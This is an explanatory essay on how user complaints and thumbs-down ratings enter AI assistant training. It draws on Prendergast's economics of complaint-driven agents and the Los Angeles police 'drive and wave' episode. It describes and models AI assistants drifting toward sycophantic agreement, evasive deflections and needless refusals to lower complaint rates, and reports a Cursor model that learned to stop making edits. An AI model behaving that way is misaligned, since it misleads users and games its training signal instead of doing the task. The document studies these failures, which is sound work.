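# Complaint Rates and Thumbs-Down Ratings as Training Targets for AI Assistants

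## How complaints and thumbs-down ratings become training targets

Suppose a person with the flu asks an AI assistant how many days of leftover antibiotics it takes to clear the virus. The assistant answers that antibiotics do nothing against viruses. The user, who wanted a number of days, clicks the thumbs-down button. The company that runs the assistant now has a record of the conversation with a negative rating and no indication that the reply was right.

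Companies collect thumbs-down ratings from users, and some train their models to draw fewer of them. A complaint signal is any sign of a user's displeasure that a company can log. The complaint rate is the share of an assistant's replies or conversations that draw one. Task success means that a reply did what the user needed, as judged by a test, an expert or later events rather than by the user's immediate reaction. A reply can succeed at its task and still draw a complaint, as the antibiotics reply did.

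Most of the time, a lower complaint rate probably means the assistant is helping users more. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the thumbs-down as a useful signal because it usually means something went wrong. But training rewards any change in a model's behaviour that lowers the complaint rate, and only some of those changes help the user.

### What the companies log

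A thumbs-down is easy to log because it is attached to a particular reply. In Ask AI, an assistant for business software, each rating covers one answer, including any table or diagram in it, and a thumbs-down may prompt the user for reasons and an optional comment, according to HighLevel's *How to Provide Feedback on Ask AI Responses*. The big chat companies keep more than the rating. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that rating a reply lets the company train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. For the consumer versions of Claude, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, according to *Is my data used for model training?* Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy, but it also means that if the flu patient starts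 a new chat a week later and mentions that the assistant was right, nobody can connect that message to the thumbs-down.

Business customers get a different default. The commercial edition of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* rules out training on their conversations unless they report feedback or a bug, or otherwise agree to it. Clicking a rating button can therefore make a business conversation eligible for training, though the owner of a team account can switch the buttons off.

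These logs contain a lot of praise. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude conversations, lists 42,857 rated samples for October 2024, 75.7% of them with a thumbs-up. It warns that people who rate conversations are a self-selected group whose conversations may differ from ordinary use.

Users typically flag or report a reply because they think it was dangerous or abusive, which is a more serious complaint than a thumbs-down, and a safety team may see it first. When a conversation is reviewed for safety, Anthropic may use it to train the models its safeguards team uses to enforce the usage rules. That training has a different purpose from making Claude's answers more likeable. Support complaints are harder to use. They arrive through a help desk, often well after the conversation, and many are about a bill or an outage. Somebody has to work out which reply, if any, the customer means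 before the complaint can serve as a label.

Users often express displeasure by typing "no, that's wrong" and trying again, without pressing a button or contacting a help desk, so software has to find those messages. Futurism's *Rage Counter* reported that leaked code from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, checks messages against a list of phrases such as "wtf" and "this sucks" and writes "is_negative: true" to an analytics log when it finds a match. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed that the company uses this as one of its signals of whether people are having a good experience. A commentator interviewed by Scientific American said that matching phrases costs almost nothing, whereas running a language model over every message would be expensive at that scale. The same commentator described the log entry as a measure of product health that does not change the model's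 replies.

A phrase list will miss users who express disappointment politely. Researchers with fewer messages to process can use a language model instead, which takes more computation. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gave whole conversations to a model, which picked out the feedback in users' follow-up messages and sorted it into categories. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest other possible signals that are less explicit, such as whether the user continues the conversation and whether they come back the next day.

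### Four routes into a model

Given a conversation, an assistant model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and the software picks one at random using those probabilities. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. For the flu question, a policy might give 80% probability to replies that correct the mistake, 5% to replies that go along with it, and 15% to replies that decline to answer (these numbers are invented). Training changes these probabilities, and complaint signals can enter training in several ways.

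The simplest method is to let users' reactions decide which conversations the model trains on. Developers train the model to imitate the replies users liked and discard the rest. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, built a small-scale version. A small language model worked through 30 tasks a day for a simulated user. A second model read the user's reaction to each attempt, without seeing the attempt, and sorted it into yes, no or unclear. Each night the first model trained on the attempts marked yes. In a customer-service test, the simulated customer could see the conversation but not the database behind it. The second model read the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent. The model was very small and the customers were software, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about commercial assistants, but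 the same problem could arise with human users because they too can react only to what they can see.

Training a reward model is the more elaborate route, and it comes out of a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, developers train a model to produce replies that people, or a model imitating those people, rate highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which followed instructions much better. They worked in three steps:

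1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 or so prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, the reward.
3. The policy wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring replies more probable.

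If replies A and B to the same prompt have rewards r(A) and r(B), the modelled probability that a contractor prefers A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Step three also includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the model it started from. Ouyang and colleagues added it because a policy optimized hard enough for reward will produce replies that the reward model overrates.

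Thumbs-down data can be used in the same way, except that each reply has its own label instead of a ranking: y = 1 if the user clicked thumbs-down and y = 0 if not. The reward model now estimates p, the probability of a thumbs-down, and its training minimises −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which penalises confident wrong estimates. The policy then gets a higher reward for replies with a lower p. Meta has built a binary reward model like this for heart reactions, and OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs data to the April 2025 ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists thumbs feedback among the signals the company normally uses to teach its models how to behave. OpenAI combines these ratings with scores for correctness and safety, among other things, and the weight on each signal affects how the model replies.

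Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the good and bad labels, raising the probability of replies users liked and lowering the probability of those they didn't. The KTO method does this with single labelled replies. The company behind the coding editor Cursor has trained its models on how users respond to them.

The last route is choosing which finished version of a model to release, without changing the model itself. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares how they behave. OpenAI runs one on a small number of users once a candidate has passed its safety checks, and looks at thumbs ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. If it releases the version with fewer thumbs-downs, complaints have shaped the public's assistant without entering a training set. The Claude Code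 swearing log could have the same effect if anyone consults it before a release. Han and colleagues propose screening candidates before users try them, by scoring their replies with a reward model that predicts user reactions and holding back any candidate that scores worse than the current version. Choosing between two or three finished versions has a weak effect compared with thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, but the effect accumulates over successive releases, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year.

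### Paid annotators and users

Replacing contractors' rankings with users' clicks looks like a change of supplier. It changes rather more than that.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screened them with a test, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that one of the four selection criteria was agreement with OpenAI's own researchers. The contractors compared replies, and even with this screening and guidance, any two of them agreed on which was better only about 73% of the time. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes ranking replies as the common practice and notes that the winning reply need not be correct, only better than the others on the screen.

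Users get no instructions for rating and usually see one reply, though ChatGPT sometimes shows two and asks for a choice. Comparing two replies to the same question cancels out whatever is annoying about the question itself, but a rating of a single reply includes it. Someone who learns that they owe a tax penalty may click thumbs-down on even the best possible answer. A reward model trained on enough such clicks could end up giving lower scores to replies because of their topic or because they contain bad news.

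Han and colleagues tested how much the lack of pairs matters. They took a public dataset in which annotators had compared two replies, removed one reply from each pair at random, and labelled the remaining replies 1 if the annotator had preferred them and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these unpaired labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on intact pairs, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. This is decent evidence that the format is workable, but it is no evidence about users, because every label still came from an annotator who had looked at both replies.

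The larger difference may be that users rate answers to their own questions. John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT team, has said that whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the reply is an important and understudied question. He thinks sycophancy probably results when one person does both, a remark that Lambert (2025) takes up in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. An annotator who doesn't have the flu and isn't hoping to treat it with antibiotics has no personal reason to dislike being told that they don't work on viruses.

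One argument for training on user feedback is that users know what they wanted, while annotators have to guess. Ouyang and colleagues concede that the guess may be wrong. Han and colleagues go further and argue that expert annotators following a company's guidelines don't represent the people who use the product. But it is often harder for users to tell whether they got what they wanted, especially when they asked because they didn't know the answer.

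### What can lower a complaint rate

If only dissatisfied users complain, the complaint rate is a product of two probabilities:

P(complaint) = P(user is dissatisfied) × P(user complains, given dissatisfaction)

Stray clicks and pranks would add a small extra term, which can wait. Neither factor mentions task success. To see how much room that leaves, take 1,000 replies from an imaginary assistant. In 100 of them the reply is bad and the user notices. In another 100 the reply is bad and the user doesn't notice. In a third 100 the reply is right but unwelcome, like the antibiotics answer, and the remaining 700 are right and welcome. That makes 200 dissatisfied users, and if one in twenty complains, the company logs 10 complaints. Here are four ways to cut the number to 5:

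| What changes | Bad replies | Dissatisfied users | Share of them who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 200 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| The assistant gets right what it visibly got wrong | 100 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| The same mistakes become harder to notice | 200 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Agreeable falsehoods replace the unwelcome truths | 300 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Dissatisfied users become less inclined to complain | 200 | 200 | 2.5% | 5 |

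Only the first of these changes helps anyone, and one of them makes the assistant 50% worse. All four have the same value in the last column, which is the only information training uses when complaints are the sole target. The model will therefore drift toward whichever change is easiest to reach from where it starts. It may not be able to solve a hard problem that it used to get wrong, but it can almost always agree with the user.

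A product is also zero whenever either factor is zero, so an assistant can receive no complaints and still be useless. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, makes a similar point about harm, noting that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless. Users would presumably give such an assistant many thumbs-downs in its first week, but then most would leave, and the few who stayed would be those who didn't mind its answers. Counting thumbs-ups as well helps a little, because "I don't know" earns none. Using task success as the target fixes this directly, because a reply that attempts nothing doesn't complete the task.

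Two kinds of behaviour can lower complaints without serving the user. One is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of the truth or the user's own interest. A sycophantic reply to the flu patient would name a number of days. The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) document on how its models should behave, gives a milder example. A user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't have the traditional 5-7-5 syllables, and the bad reply praises its vivid imagery without mentioning the syllables.

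Evasiveness means lowering the chance of a complaint by not committing to anything. It can take the form of a needless refusal, a deflection, an unnecessary question, silence, or ending the conversation early. The flu patient might hear that the assistant can't discuss medication. In a Model Spec example, a user asks what happened at Tiananmen Square and the bad reply suggests talking about something else. Evasiveness can be hard to identify because refusals and questions are often right. OpenAI wants its models to ask for details before writing a Valentine's card to somebody's husband. But when a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the model to answer for Rochester, New York, and note that the user may have meant another one. It treats asking which Rochester first as a mistake.

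Evasiveness is also the less reliable of the two ways to avoid bad ratings, because its success depends on who is rating. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and Bai and colleagues blame this for an earlier assistant that could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation. Users tend to dislike being refused, even when the refusal is justified, as Han and colleagues found when their reward model gave low scores to some valid refusals.

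## What economics and a police reform show about agents judged by complaints

Employers faced a version of this problem long before AI developers did. Most managers can't watch every transaction, so they rely on customers to report the bad ones, and employees learn to avoid complaints. Employees often do this by doing the job well. The economist Canice Prendergast has studied cases where they avoid complaints in other ways, first in theory and then with records from the Los Angeles Police Department.

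His theory has three parties: a principal who wants a job done properly, an agent who does the job, and a consumer whom the agent deals with. Economists use "agent" for anyone who acts on another's behalf, and Prendergast's agents are all people. The most important factor is whether the consumer and the principal want the same thing. A diner and a restaurant owner both want hot food and a polite waiter, so their preferences are congruent. Someone applying for a disability benefit wants approval whether or not he qualifies, while the agency wants to approve only people who qualify, so their preferences diverge.

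Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, found that when consumers and the principal want the same thing, consumer feedback improves the agent's decisions, and giving consumers more information always helps. When their preferences diverge, feedback can do more harm than good, and the principal may be right to make complaining harder.

### Why an official gives in

Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, works through the mechanism. An official has to approve or deny an application, and half of all applications deserve approval. Events then run in this order:

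1. The principal announces how often he will investigate each kind of case, and what penalty the official pays if an investigation finds that she decided wrongly.
2. The official studies the application. She reaches the right conclusion with probability q, which is at least 50% and is higher if she makes an effort.
3. She approves or denies.
4. The consumer, who knows the right answer, complains or keeps quiet.
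5. The principal investigates or leaves the case alone. An investigation costs money and may come up empty, but any answer it produces is correct. If it shows that the official was wrong, the principal reverses her decision and she pays the penalty.

Complaining takes the consumer a tiny amount of effort, and an investigation could only confirm a correct decision, so he never complains about one.

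In the restaurant case this works very well. The consumer complains if and only if the agent makes a mistake, so when there is no complaint, the principal knows that nothing went wrong. He can put all his effort into complaints. The agent has no reason to go against her own judgement, since that would only make a complaint more likely.

Suppose the consumer wants approval, deserved or not. Prendergast gives the example of a lazy student, who values an A as much as a hard-working student does. An applicant the official wrongly denies will complain, but one she wrongly approves will keep quiet, as will everyone she rightly approves. The principal therefore can't tell which of the many silent cases are mistakes.

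Consider an official who has concluded that she ought to deny an application. If she does, there is a 1 − q chance that she is wrong, in which case the consumer complains and the principal investigates successfully with probability r_c. If she approves it instead, she is going against a conclusion that is right with probability q. Nobody complains, and she pays the penalty only if the principal happens to look into that approval, which he does with probability r_a. She will deny the application only if

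(1 − q) × r_c ≤ q × r_a

This is the truth-telling condition. The size of the penalty multiplies both sides and cancels out, so punishing mistakes more harshly does nothing to stop her from giving in.

Suppose q = 80%. If the principal investigates every complaint, an honest denial carries a 20% risk of a penalty, and he must investigate at least a quarter of approvals to make an undeserved approval equally risky. He may not want to investigate that many, because investigations are expensive and only one approval in five is a mistake. In Prendergast's example with quadratic costs (an investigation rate of r costs r²/2), a principal who weighs the cost of investigating against the mistakes he would correct looks into every complaint and 20% of approvals. An undeserved approval then carries a risk of 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, less than the 20% risk from an honest denial, so the official approves. With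 these costs, the condition fails for every official who is less than perfectly accurate.

Better-informed consumers can make this worse. Prendergast's applicants spot every wrongful denial, but suppose they spotted only 70% of them and the principal left the other denials alone. The risk from an honest denial would drop from 20% to 14%, which is below 16%, so the official would go back to denying applications she thinks she should deny. A campaign to teach applicants their rights would push the risk back up to 20%, with no matching rise in complaints about undeserved approvals, and she would start approving those applications again.

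The principal can restore honesty by ignoring some complaints that he knows are valid and by checking more of the approvals that nobody complained about, and the best policy does both. Solving Prendergast's example for an official who is right 80% of the time means investigating about 95% of complaints and 24% of approvals. For an official who is right 53% of the time, the rates are about 71% and 63%. The principal ignores more valid complaints about bad officials than about good ones because bad officials are less sure they are right and so more tempted to give in. He carries out more investigations on average and corrects fewer mistakes than under the policy that the official defeats by approving everything.

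He can also make officials take longer over each decision, so that they are surer of it and have less to fear from a complaint. Prendergast thinks this explains much of what people hate about government offices, including the delays and the indifference to complaints. Prendergast (2016) later argues that agencies whose services have no price will ignore the most credible complaints.

These results depend on only one party being able to complain. Prendergast says the model fits best where the people who lose from an undeserved favour don't know about it or aren't organised enough to protest. How easily the principal can check for favours also matters. A car dealer who keeps a customer happy by handing over a Mercedes for the price of a Toyota will soon be in trouble, because the owner can count the cars. A cinema employee who lets a 15-year-old into an R-rated film probably won't be, because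 the till records the ticket sale but not the customer's age.

### A simplified example

An example with invented numbers, much simpler than Prendergast's model, makes the arithmetic easier to follow. An official is 80% sure that she should deny an application. She earns w for a correct decision and nothing for a wrong one. A denial draws a complaint with probability 0.4, and she loses c for every complaint, whether or not it is justified. Approvals never draw complaints.

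- Denying is worth 0.8w − 0.4c.
- Approving is worth 0.2w.

She denies the application only if 0.6w is greater than 0.4c, that is, if c is below 1.5w. If a correct decision earns her $100 and a complaint costs her $100, denying is worth $40 and approving $20, so she denies it, as she should. If a complaint costs $200, denying is worth nothing and approving is still worth $20, so she approves an application that she is fairly sure is bad. Once c is above 2.5w, she approves even when she is certain that the application is bad. If w is zero, so that only complaints affect her pay, she approves everything at any positive c.

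This official is worse off than Prendergast's in one way, because any complaint hurts her, while Prendergast's official is penalized only when an investigation finds that she was wrong. This official expects to be wrong in 20% of such denials but draws complaints for 40% of them, so at least half of the complaints are about decisions she got right. Her situation is closer to what happened in Los Angeles and to a thumbs-down button, where users lose nothing by clicking and usually no one checks whether the click was deserved.

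### The Los Angeles police, 1998 to 2006

Crimes by officers in an anti-gang squad in the Rampart area of Los Angeles came to light in 1997. One officer had robbed a bank, and another had stolen three kilos of cocaine from the evidence room. More than 100 convictions were overturned, and settlements cost the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) $125 million. In 1998 the department adopted a rule that sent every complaint from the public to its Internal Affairs Division and required an investigation of each one. *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) examines how officers responded to the rule.

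Complaints from the public rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998, stayed about the same in 1999, rose to 9,244 in 2000 and fell to 7,450 in 2001. The department removed 44 officers for wrongdoing in 1999, up from an average of 13 a year between 1992 and 1997. Even officers who had done nothing wrong had reason to worry, because the department would not promote or transfer anyone with an open complaint, and the average investigation in 1999 took 8.8 months. Many officers believed that gang members were coordinating false complaints against the most effective police. In a 1999 survey, 80% of officers surveyed said they feared punishment for an honest mistake, and 58% said that a complaint from the public had harmed their career.

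The rule lasted until the LAPD could no longer keep up with it. In November 2002 the monitor of a reform agreement with the US Department of Justice warned that the number of complaints had nearly halted the process. Five days later the LAPD announced internally that commanding officers could dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. It did not publicise the change, and people went on filing more than 5,000 complaints a year, but the number it upheld fell from 5,105 in 2002 to 1,899 in 2005. In the last quarters of 2006, 2007 and 2008, the LAPD upheld only 41 of 2,095 complaints from the public about discourtesy, unauthorised force, racial profiling or discrimination.

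Prendergast measured how much policing the officers did by the arrest-to-crime rate, the number of arrests divided by the number of recorded crimes. He compared the officers with the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which polices neighbouring areas with a similar population and did not change its oversight in these years.

| | 1998 to 2002 | By 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| LAPD arrest-to-crime rate, all crimes | down 40% | back to its 1998 level |
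| LAPD arrest-to-crime rate, serious crimes | down 29% | about half the fall recovered |
| LAPD narcotics arrests | down 40–45% | back to their 1998 level |
| Sheriff's arrest-to-crime rate, all crimes | changed by 4% at most | changed by 4% at most |

Most of the fall came in 2000, two years after the reform. Prendergast attributes the delay to the slow complaints process, since officers had to see what happened to their colleagues before they understood the risk. Officers called the new style of policing "drive and wave". An official review panel, quoted in ProMarket, heard repeatedly that officers without a radio call would "smile and wave", and found a common belief that the way to win promotion was to answer radio calls and "do no more than is absolutely necessary". In Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, Prendergast says the officers seemed to reason that "if they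 don't arrest people, they won't get into trouble."

Some of the changes in the officers' behavior were ones the reformers wanted. After the department relaxed the rule, use of force per serious crime rose by about 35%, so strict handling of complaints had probably been holding force down. Prendergast says a fall in arrests isn't necessarily bad if some of the lost arrests had depended on excessive force, and he does not present the study as an argument against police reform.

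### Suspects had a voice and victims had little

Prendergast's explanation for the retreat is that the reform gave much more power to one group of people affected by police work than to another. A suspect can complain that an officer used too much force. A victim can complain that an officer did too little. In his model, an officer who has no intention of using excessive force still has to decide whether to get involved at all, and he does so only if

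B + V × D ≥ ε × S × D

B is what the officer gains from getting involved, such as the satisfaction of making an arrest, minus the effort. D is the penalty for misconduct. S is the chance that a suspect's complaint about force ends in that penalty, and V is the same chance for a victim's complaint about neglect. ε is the chance that an encounter gets out of hand, or that investigators later misread a proper one. If ε were zero, an honest officer would have nothing to fear from S. The survey suggests that officers thought ε was far from zero. On Prendergast's reading, the 1998 rule raised S a great deal and barely changed V, which made driving past the better choice for many officers.

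There is decent evidence that V was low. Police make an arrest for only about 20% of serious crimes even in normal times, so a burglary victim who hears nothing can't tell whether the officer tried. The department punished neglect of duty mostly for breaches of procedure, such as miscounting money. In the first quarter of 2005, only 9 of the 71 neglect complaints it upheld involved a failure to investigate properly. *Going the Extra Mile* (2025) found that in Chicago the burden of complaining deters people from giving feedback about the police, especially potential crime victims seeking help.

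The narcotics figures are weaker evidence than they look. Drug crimes usually have no victim to call the police, so they are the safest for officers to ignore. Narcotics arrests fell more than other arrests, but not by much. One passage of the study compares drops of 40% and 34%, and the station-by-station analysis shows no strong pattern. Prendergast reasonably takes the small gap as a sign that victims had little influence even over crimes that had victims. But a large gap would also have fit his theory, as a sign that officers withdrew where no victim could object.

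He compares the situation with ordering from Amazon. A customer whose package doesn't arrive will complain, so Amazon can assume that a package came if it hears nothing. When a police department hears nothing from a suspect, the officer may have behaved properly or may never have got out of the car.

### How much the complaint rule explains

The comparison with the Sheriff's Department rules out explanations that would have affected the whole county, such as a change in the kinds of crime people were committing. Nine of the Sheriff's stations are surrounded by LAPD territory, and their arrest-to-crime rate also barely moved. The FBI and the California Highway Patrol, which make some arrests inside the LAPD's area, did not show the same fall and recovery either. Prendergast also checked whether officers had changed which incidents they recorded as crimes. The pattern was much the same when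 he divided arrests by phone calls to the police instead of by recorded crimes.

The Rampart scandal is harder to rule out as a cause of the drop in arrests, because it involved the LAPD and not the Sheriff's Department. Officers might have pulled back out of shame or caution, regardless of the complaint rule. Prendergast replies that the scandal broke in 1997 and 1998 while arrests fell in 2000, although official reviews and press coverage were still extensive in late 2000. He also points to the much bigger public outcry in 1992, after a jury acquitted the officers who had beaten Rodney King. On a comparable measure, arrests relative to crime fell by 18% then, compared with 39% after 1998. This suggests that Rampart didn't cause the whole drop, but it also shows that a scandal can cause a sizeable one.

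The recovery after 2002 is better evidence, because the public didn't know about the change and a backlog of paperwork had prompted it. But the department had also changed chiefs, from Bernard Parks to William Bratton, and a comparison with the Sheriff's Department can't separate the effect of the new chief from that of the new complaint rule.

The 40% figure is also raw. Prendergast compared LAPD and Sheriff's stations statistically, looking only at serious crimes. For 1999 to 2002, he found an average fall of about 26% when every station and type of crime counted equally, and 12% when common crimes counted for more. After 2002 the rate recovered about half of the fall in the first version and all of it in the second. So the complaint rule probably did cause officers to withdraw, but the effect could be well under 40%.

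Results in Chicago were different. *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct* (Ba and Rivera, 2019) found that closer oversight improved relations with the public without increasing crime. The paper studied what happened after the police union sent officers memos about how complaints could affect their careers, and Prendergast calls it the closest parallel to his own work. Rivera (2023) reports that reported misconduct fell while officers' activity did not change, but that activity declined after a major scandal. *Strengthening Police Oversight* (2022) uses the near-random assignment of complaints to supervising investigators. It found that officers whose complaints went to stricter supervisors made more arrests before a scandal and fewer after it.

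Even where officers do pull back, the harm varies. Homicides in the LAPD's area rose by 49% between 1998 and 2002 while staying flat in the Sheriff's areas, but Prendergast warns that LAPD homicides were already on a different trend, and he draws no conclusion about crime overall. In Seattle, officers made far fewer stops after a federal investigation began in 2011, and *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?* (Campbell, 2025) found no detectable effect on public safety. So people who answer to complaints don't always stop working. Los Angeles combined automatic investigations, frozen promotions and little say for victims, which together may have made it so attractive for officers to drive past and wave instead of stepping in.

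### From officers to trained models

Complaints about AI assistants are lopsided in the same way. If an assistant agrees with a user's mistake, the user has no reason to click thumbs-down, just as an applicant has no reason to report an undeserved approval. People outside the conversation have even less influence on the ratings. If a user asks for help with an unfair email about a colleague, only the user can rate the draft.

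The flu patient who asked about antibiotics differs in an important way from the benefit applicant, who may know that he doesn't qualify. The patient wants to get better and would prefer the truth if he understood it, so good advice serves his interests even though he rates it badly. Better information would help him, although it makes things worse at the benefits office. A user who wants to hear that he was right in an argument with his wife is more like the applicant.

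Assistants can also avoid acting by giving evasive replies. This is only loosely like an officer driving past a suspect, because the suspect is glad to be left alone, while a user who gets no help will often be annoyed. Inaction is rewarded only when trying and failing draws more complaints than not trying. Under roughly those conditions, a model at Cursor, the coding editor, learned to stop making edits.

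Complaints can also steer effort towards the people most likely to complain. Slough (2022), in *Squeaky Wheels and Inequality in Bureaucratic Service Provision*, had callers phone local government offices across Colombia with questions about two anti-poverty programmes. Callers who seemed lower class got substantially less information than callers who seemed lower-middle class, but the gap disappeared where politicians were unlikely to check up on the officials. None of the callers complained, so the officials seem to have acted on a guess about who would. A model trained on complaint signals could likewise serve some users better than others, if it can tell from a message what sort of user wrote it.

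The officers decided to keep driving because they had careers to protect and had heard what happened to colleagues, but those motives don't carry over to AI. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024), which adapts this branch of economics to AI, assumes that nobody can motivate an AI system with money. A language model doesn't need to want fewer complaints or know that anyone is counting them, since training on complaints makes some replies less probable and others more so. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) says only that a system optimised on users' feedback behaves "as if" it valued what users do. Officers could therefore change their behaviour after hearing a rumour, whereas a model usually has to produce the low-complaint reply during training before training can reinforce it.

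Officers also had reasons to make arrests that were unrelated to complaints (the B in Prendergast's condition), and even at the lowest point they made arrests at 60% of the old rate. A model trained only to avoid complaints has no B, so it is like the official with w = 0, who approves everything. The KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the one it started from, may preserve some good behavior, but it doesn't reward correct answers. If developers add a reward for task success, they choose w and c themselves, and they can get the ratio wrong without noticing because a c that is too high also produces a low complaint rate.

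Prendergast's preferred remedy for the police was to check a random sample of unsolved cases, whether or not a victim had complained. He was wary of rewarding arrests directly, because that would encourage false arrests and more force. Developers can similarly grade a random sample of the replies that drew no complaint. This is easy for code with a good set of tests, but for medical or personal advice, graders may have too little information to tell whether a reply was good.

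## How training on negative labels shifts a model's replies

An official who loses money for complaints and earns nothing for correct decisions will approve every application. A language model trained only on complaints changes less abruptly. It starts with a probability for each reply, and training scales each probability up or down according to a short formula.

This example uses the flu question again, with the same starting mix of replies: 80% corrections, 5% agreements and 15% deflections, where the assistant declines to answer. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 6% of corrections, 1% of agreements and 2% of deflections. These rates are invented too, and the results below depend on them.

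### What a missing rating counts as

A reward model first has to learn those three percentages from the logs. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss given earlier, where p is the predicted chance of a thumbs-down. If 60 of 1,000 corrections get a thumbs-down, the average loss is −[0.06 log p + 0.94 log(1 − p)], which is lowest at p = 0.06. With enough data, the reward model therefore predicts the share of similar replies that carry the label.

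But most of the other 940 users never rated the reply, and the 6% figure comes from counting them as satisfied. A developer could instead drop the unrated replies or count them as bad. The table adds some invented thumbs-ups to show how much this choice matters.

| Per 1,000 replies | Corrections | Agreements | Deflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Thumbs-up | 40 | 90 | 5 |
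| No rating | 900 | 900 | 975 |
| Predicted chance of a bad label, if unrated counts as good | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| The same, if the developer drops unrated replies | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| The same, if unrated counts as bad | 96% | 91% | 99.5% |

Developers who count unrated replies as good assume that users who click nothing are content. Those who drop unrated replies assume that the rated ones are representative, unless they correct for users being more likely to rate some replies than others. If developers count unrated replies as bad, a reply counts as good only if a user praises it.

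In this example, deflections score almost as well as agreements when silence counts as good. Under the other two rules, they score worst of the three reply types because hardly anyone praises them. Agreements score best under all three rules, so changing the rule does not reduce sycophancy.

Han and colleagues trained Meta's heart-reaction model by labelling a reply 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't, so a reply with no reaction counted as bad. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, which means a model that never predicted one would be right about 99.9% of the time. The researchers therefore sampled replies with hearts more heavily, until these made up 10% of a million training examples. This keeps the predictions in the same order but widens the gaps between them. A reply with a true 0.1% chance of a heart now scores about 10%, and one with a true 1% chance scores about 53%.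 The size of the gaps matters when a developer adds the score to other rewards or weighs it against a KL penalty.

### How far the replies move

The rest of the example counts silence as good and gives the policy a reward of −1 for each complaint. In standard RLHF, developers train the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL

KL is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the replies that the new policy gives, and β sets the price of moving away from the old one. Shifting a little probability from one reply to another raises the total whenever r − β log(new/old) is higher for the second reply, where r is a reply's reward. At the optimum no such shift helps, so this quantity must be equal for all replies. Rearranging gives

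new probability = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, state the same result. With β = 0.01, the flu example works out as follows.

| Reply | Old probability | Average reward r | exp(r/β) | Old × exp(r/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the user | 80% | −0.06 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 | 5% |
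| Agree | 5% | −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.018 | 45% |
| Deflect | 15% | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.020 | 50% |

The complaint rate falls from 5.2% to 1.7%, but the share of users who hear the truth also falls, from 80% to 5%.

The value of β means little on its own, because only the ratio r/β enters the formula. At β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.05 between two kinds of reply changes the odds between them by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. At β = 0.1, corrections would still make up 72% of replies. At β = 0.005, they would almost vanish, with agreement at 71% and deflection at 29%. Deflection is common at intermediate values of β because it started out three times as common as agreement, but agreement overtakes it as β gets smaller because agreement draws the fewest complaints.

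Now suppose that the logging software discards deflections as non-answers. They then score 0, which is the best possible score when every other reward is negative. The optimum becomes about 1% correction, 11% agreement and 88% deflection. Cursor had a similar problem when it discarded its coding model's broken tool calls (commands sent to other software). Giving the discarded deflections the average score of about −0.05 would cut them to 4% of replies, but agreement would rise to 87%.

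With the deflections back in the data, an extra reward of 0.05 for each true correction restores corrections to about 88%. This reward is a twentieth of the penalty for one complaint, and is just enough to close the gap between corrections and agreements. A reward of 0.03 would restore corrections to only 51%. Reducing the complaint penalty can't do as well, because even a penalty of zero leaves corrections at 80%. However, the extra reward requires someone to check whether each correction is true.

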